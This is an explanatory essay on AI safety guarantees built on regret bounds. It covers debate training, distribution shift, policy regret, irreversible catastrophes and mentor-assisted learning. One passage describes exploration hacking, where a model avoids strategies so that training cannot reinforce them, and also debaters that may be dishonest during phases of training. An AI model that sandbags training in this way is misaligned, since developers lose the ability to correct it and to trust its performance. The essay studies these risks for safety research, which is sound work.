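The support from regret bounds may not extend to claim 1. Debate is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so if both players have low regret, their average strategies over time approach an equilibrium. But Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that the strategies the players actually use can cycle or behave chaotically.

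In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time. Two learners may instead cycle, favouring heads for a while and then tails. Their long-run averages are close to one half, but at most moments an opponent could exploit their current strategies. Similarly, debaters could be honest on average over training, but developers deploy the current weights, which could come from a dishonest phase.

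Developers could pick a saved version of the model at random for each debate, which would reproduce the average strategy. Averaging the versions' weights wouldn't reproduce it, because a network's behaviour isn't linear in its weights. But using old versions would undo the latest retraining, which claim 3 depends on.

Cai and colleagues' remedy converts the average strategy of one learning method into the current strategy of a new one. It requires payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy, which holds when strategies are probabilities over a list of options but not when they are the weights of a neural network. When players see only the payoffs of their own actions, guaranteeing a result ten times closer to equilibrium takes about 100,000 times as many rounds. Researchers don't yet fully understand the best achievable speed of convergence even for simple two-player zero-sum games,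 according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026).

The debate theorem also concerns an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. No theorem shows that this reaches the equilibrium with neural networks. Irving and Pfau have since helped to found Resolution, a non-profit for alignment research. Its founders wrote in 2026 that they aim to prove guarantees of this type only under assumptions about the training process, not for neural networks. They also accept that debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria.

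### A fixed distribution of questions

The regret bound holds for any sequence of inputs, but the debate theorem holds only on average over a fixed distribution of questions. A debater that is wrong on 1 per cent of that distribution could be wrong every time if all the questions in deployment come from that 1 per cent. If no question becomes more than five times as common as in training, the error rate can rise to at most 5 per cent. The residual-error term therefore requires assuming a limit on how far the distribution of questions can shift in deployment.

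The agent itself contributes to the shift, because its actions determine what the debaters argue about next. The judge may also become less reliable. In the forum discussion, a commenter worried that debate could present human judges, or models of them, with kinds of questions they had never considered. Someone replied that developers would keep the questions in deployment similar to those in training and continue retraining. This helps with gradual change, but the theorem applies to a new mixture of questions only once training has reached equilibrium on it.

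### Strategies that training never tries

Debate training shows developers only how well the debaters' actual arguments did, so this is closer to bandit feedback than to full feedback. Exp3 works with bandit feedback because it keeps trying every option, but a neural network isn't guaranteed to do this. If it would try a better strategy only once in a billion debates, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the strategy won't appear in a million debates.

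A model can pass up higher rewards by accident, or because it avoids strategies that training would reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up substantially higher rewards. Nobody knows how to obtain robust guarantees, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap in their safety case sketch.

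They are still optimistic because developers need to know only whether a model could have scored higher on a clear objective, which is a better-defined question than whether it is scheming. A critic in the forum discussion replied that a complete solution would be almost as hard as alignment itself, since developers would need to be able to get a model to reveal anything it knows that they could verify. The critic also expected debaters to keep improving with further training, so developers could not tell when they had trained them enough.

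The same critic thought it feasible to handle some forms of exploration hacking at particular levels of capability. That may be enough for the sketch, which assumes the agent is not extremely superhuman. But retraining during deployment can make the agent more capable, so developers would have to renew the evidence as the agent improves.

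## When the world reacts or a mistake cannot be undone

A regret bound can hold exactly as proved and still give no protection if the world responds to what the learner does or if a single mistake cannot be undone. Anyone judging a guarantee built on such a bound should check for both conditions.

### A first choice that fixes every later loss

Suppose a learner chooses between options A and B for a million rounds, and neither option has any loss in the first round. In every later round, both options have a loss of 0 if the learner started with A, and a loss of 1 if it started with B. A learner that starts with B loses 999,999 in total. Its regret is still zero, because regret compares strategies on the same sequence of losses, and always choosing A would also lose 999,999 on this sequence.

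Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, use a game of this kind to show that regret loses much of its meaning when the adversary can adapt. Regret compares the learner's loss with what another strategy would have lost if the adversary had still reacted to the learner's real choices. They propose policy regret instead, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed strategy if the learner had followed it from the start and the adversary had reacted to it. The learner that started with B has a policy regret of 999,999.

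No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. An adversary can work out which first choice the learner is most likely to make and attach a permanent penalty to it. With 16 options, the learner makes that choice with probability at least 1/16, so its expected policy regret over T rounds is at least about T/16.

Minimising ordinary regret can also lead to worse results. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each player scores 0.6 a round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, but defecting scores more against any given move by the opponent. If both players minimise ordinary regret, their average play settles on mutual defection. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating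 and then copies the opponent's last move, they each score 0.6 a round. Yet the ordinary regret of tit-for-tat grows in proportion to T, because the calculation leaves out the retaliation that defecting would have provoked.

### Worlds that forget

Low policy regret becomes possible if each loss depends only on the learner's current choice and its previous m choices. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each choice for a batch of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m, and treat the batch's average loss as a single observation. After the first m rounds of a batch, the losses no longer depend on choices made before the batch, so they are the ones the learner would have seen if it had always made that choice.

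The price is that the learner updates only once per batch. If its ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), its policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

When R(J) grows as J^q, the best batch length gives policy regret of order T^(1/(2−q)), so an ordinary regret bound of order √T becomes a policy regret bound of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, R(J) = √J and batches of 100, the policy regret bound is 20,100 if the adversary remembers one round and 110,100 if it remembers ten, compared with an ordinary regret bound of 1,000.

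But a short memory is not always enough. Liu and colleagues point out that players can store information about the past in their own moves. For example, an opponent that defects whenever either player defected in the previous round needs to remember only one round, yet after a single defection it will defect forever. Liu and colleagues prove that when opponents can respond to the whole history of play, low policy regret requires limits on how well both the opponents and the comparison strategy can tell different histories apart. The comparison strategy must also change slowly.

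*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) replaces the limit on memory with a limit on the adversary's total reaction to the learner's past. That total must be of order √T, or about 1,000 over a million rounds. This condition excludes the game with options A and B.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) recovers a regret rate of roughly √T for games in which the learner sees only part of the situation. The algorithm keeps the same policy for long stretches, ignores the first few episodes of each stretch while the opponent adjusts, and changes policy early if the data contradict its model. The proof assumes that the opponent's memory is limited or fades, that its responses vary smoothly with the learner's policy, that observations reveal enough about the hidden state, and that the true model is among the learner's candidates. Each episode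 also begins from a fresh starting state, so the learner's actions cannot damage the game itself.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, study language agents that learn by storing lessons in memory while their weights stay fixed. They compare each strategy on the history it would have produced, and give conditions under which average regret falls to zero or below. The proof checker Lean has verified that this conclusion follows from the conditions. Developers would still need evidence that their particular agent meets the conditions.

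### Lasting effects in Christiano's bound

Christiano's 2021 bound passes the first check because U[t] is defined to include an output's effects on everything that follows. But including them makes ρ, the stake per decision, much larger. If each unit of loss in the game with options A and B is worth £1, the first decision has a stake of £999,999. Even with a latency of one decision, the bound ρk√T is then about £1 billion, a thousand times the most the learner could lose.

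A safety case that uses this bound therefore needs evidence that the effects of each decision wear off. If a bad decision costs £1 a round and the world recovers after 100 rounds, the stake is only £100. The safety case also requires an estimate of U[t], which means predicting how people, markets and other AI systems will react to an output that the system may never give. In UK AISI's sketch, the debaters and the judge make this estimate, and any effect they consistently overlook becomes part of the residual error rate.

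### A small risk taken a million times

Suppose a system has a 0.001 chance of causing a catastrophe in each of a million rounds, while the best strategy never causes one. If each catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and the game could continue afterwards, the expected regret is 1,000. This is √T, or 0.001 per round, which would normally be a good result. But the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all million rounds is 0.999^1,000,000, which is less than one in 10^434. For a 99 per cent chance of survival, the risk per round would have to be about one in 100 million.

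Giving catastrophes a much larger loss doesn't solve the problem, because the regret bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. Safety here requires the total risk over the whole run to be close to zero, whereas an ordinary regret bound only makes the average small.

### Rehearsing catastrophes

In 2016, Christiano proposed a model in which a system can learn from catastrophes without causing any. The system acts in episodes, and each episode produces a transcript of what the system observed and did. During training, developers can ask an oracle whether any transcript, real or invented, is catastrophic. They can't consult the oracle during a real episode, and a single real catastrophe counts as failure.

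Before each episode, developers search through every possible environment for one in which the system would cause a catastrophe. If they find one, they add the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and search again. The process ends if the system is a competent online learner, because each failure they find counts as one of the limited number of mistakes it can make. The majority-vote learner with 16 experts, one of them always safe, makes at most four mistakes. The online bound is useful here because all the mistakes it permits happen during the search, before the episode begins.

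The search is the weak point, because the number of possible environments grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Christiano suggested replacing the search with a second AI system trained to find failures, but he didn't think this could work on its own. The oracle is also hard to build, because a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person. Christiano therefore wanted a team of people and AI systems that was more competent than the system under training.

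The model also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter objected that if the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only by outcomes, some environments will produce a catastrophe however the system acts. Christiano's definition partly avoids this by counting a transcript as catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision in response to plausible observations. But the oracle then has to judge whether the system should have known better, which is harder than recognising a disaster.

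### Heaven or Hell

If developers can't rehearse, the system has to learn in the real world, where trying an action may be fatal. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the basic difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One action leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the agent has no information about which is which. Either action could be the good one, so every algorithm has an expected loss of at least about half the available reward in one of the two cases.

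Most theorems about learning in changing environments avoid this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable or that the environment is occasionally reset. UK AISI's sketch also relies on resets, but a reset can't undo anything the agent has done outside the datacentre. Other theorems measure performance only from the agent's current situation. By that measure, an agent in Hell has no regret, because no action available there would do any better.

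Kosoy (2019) notes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms with low regret in this weaker sense eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. An agent can't safely learn to avoid traps by trial and error, so it must either have the necessary knowledge from the start or get it from someone else.

### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the agent a mentor. In each round the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is therefore the product of its payoffs, rather than their sum. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's.

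Plaut and colleagues want both this total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows. The agent never sees a payoff, because in reality people observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

To learn anything about inputs it hasn't asked about, the agent needs some link between them and the ones it has. The paper assumes local generalization, which means that advice for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a on input x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action. Then for some constant L and any inputs x and x′,

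|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × the distance between x and x′.

If L is 1 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's answer for x′ on x adds at most 0.01 to the risk.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with a perfectly safe mentor, worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor a question falls to zero. Catastrophe then becomes nearly certain in the worst case. In their proof, inputs are random points between 0 and 1. They divide this range into many equal sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky action. The safe action in one section gives no clue about the safe action in any other.

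With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of 1/40,000 in each section. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored, so it has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about 450,000 of them. Each error carries little risk, but together they reduce the agent's chance of survival to about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

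The result changes if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary online setting. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when one policy in the class is always right. A weaker condition, finite VC dimension, is sufficient if the adversary must draw inputs from a distribution that isn't too concentrated.

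To limit the number of mistakes, the agent runs a version of exponential weights over the mentor's possible policies, updating only when it asks the mentor a question. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input where it asked and the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. This limits the damage from each mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that total regret and the rate of questions both approach zero under this algorithm.

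The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it is worthless if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task. The need for a safe mentor is a serious restriction for systems that do work people can't evaluate, because the mentor has to know a safe action in the unfamiliar situations where the agent asks for help.

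### What the guarantee costs

An agent can easily avoid catastrophe by never doing anything useful, so the 2025 follow-up also requires high reward. It lets the agent's actions change its future situation permanently. Regret is now the mentor's total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same state and each one's actions affect its own later states. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret is almost T. Like policy regret, this measure therefore counts lasting effects.

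Plaut and colleagues prove their bound in three steps. An example setting has a million rounds, inputs described by a single number (n = 1), L = 1, and a class of policies with Littlestone dimension 1.

1. A learner that sees the mentor's action every round makes at most one mistake. If it instead sees the action in a random 31,600 rounds, or about one in 32, it makes at most about 32 mistakes in expectation.
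2. The agent also asks whenever the nearest relevant example is more than 0.001 away. Each mistake then adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 0.032.
3. Irreversible differences between the agent's path and the mentor's are therefore rare. Even if each costs the agent all its later reward, regret is at most about 32,000, or 3 per cent of the maximum.

In general, when it takes n numbers to describe an input, both regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This is slower than T, so the averages shrink as T grows, but for large n they shrink very slowly. These figures, which leave out constants and logarithmic factors, show how slowly.

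| Numbers per input (n) | Average regret after a million rounds | Rounds needed to reach 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion |
| 5 | 32% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

With ten numbers per input, the agent would also ask for help in about half of all rounds. The omitted factors can be large too. If the class has only a finite VC dimension, the bound gains a factor of about ln T. For a million rounds that factor is about 14, which would raise 3 per cent to 44 per cent.

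The rates are poor because the agent has to ask questions across the whole space of inputs, and the number of questions needed grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues think that giving the agent a set of examples in advance could help considerably. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It requires a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has one. It also has to see the full state of its environment and know the class of policies that contains the mentor's. The theorem establishes that an agent can learn to act well with less and less help in a world with irreversible mistakes, but its rates are much too weak to support a safety case for a system whose inputs are long documents or computer files.

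### A list of possible worlds

Kosoy avoids having to measure similarity by giving the agent a finite list of hypotheses about how the world and its adviser behave. The agent starts by treating them as equally likely and updates its beliefs as it observes more. It draws one hypothesis at random according to those beliefs and follows the best policy under it for a stretch of time. It takes the policy's next action only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list, and otherwise lets the adviser choose. This is safe if the adviser never enters a trap and the true hypothesis is still on the list.

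The adviser must also have some minimum chance of choosing the best action, but it can otherwise be mediocre. The agent's long-run performance still approaches the best possible, whereas the mentor theorems only guarantee that it approaches the mentor's. If rewards matter over roughly a million rounds, Kosoy's bounds, ignoring constants, are of order 32,000 for regret (3 per cent) and 32 for the number of times the agent defers to the adviser. But the worst-case regret bound also grows as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. For 16 hypotheses this factor is 64, which would raise the regret bound from 3 per cent to more than 100 per cent. Extra hypotheses therefore raise this bound much more than extra options raise the bound for exponential weights.

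The greater difficulty is that the list must contain the true hypothesis. If every hypothesis on the list wrongly implies that the adviser might take some action, the agent can take that action without asking and fall into a trap. The regret theorem for exponential weights does not need this assumption.

Kosoy has since acknowledged that if users' beliefs are too complex for an AI system's prior to model, the regret bound guarantees nothing, although the system may be capable of catastrophic harm. To cover this case, Kosoy proposed a second requirement that running the system should never leave people worse off than following a fairly safe baseline policy. The system might meet this requirement by acting only on predictions of users' answers that it has tested, and otherwise following the baseline. But Kosoy conceded that this may be impossible for a system that relies on debate. Testing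 can show how a person answers a question, but it can't rule out that an argument the person hasn't heard would change the answer.
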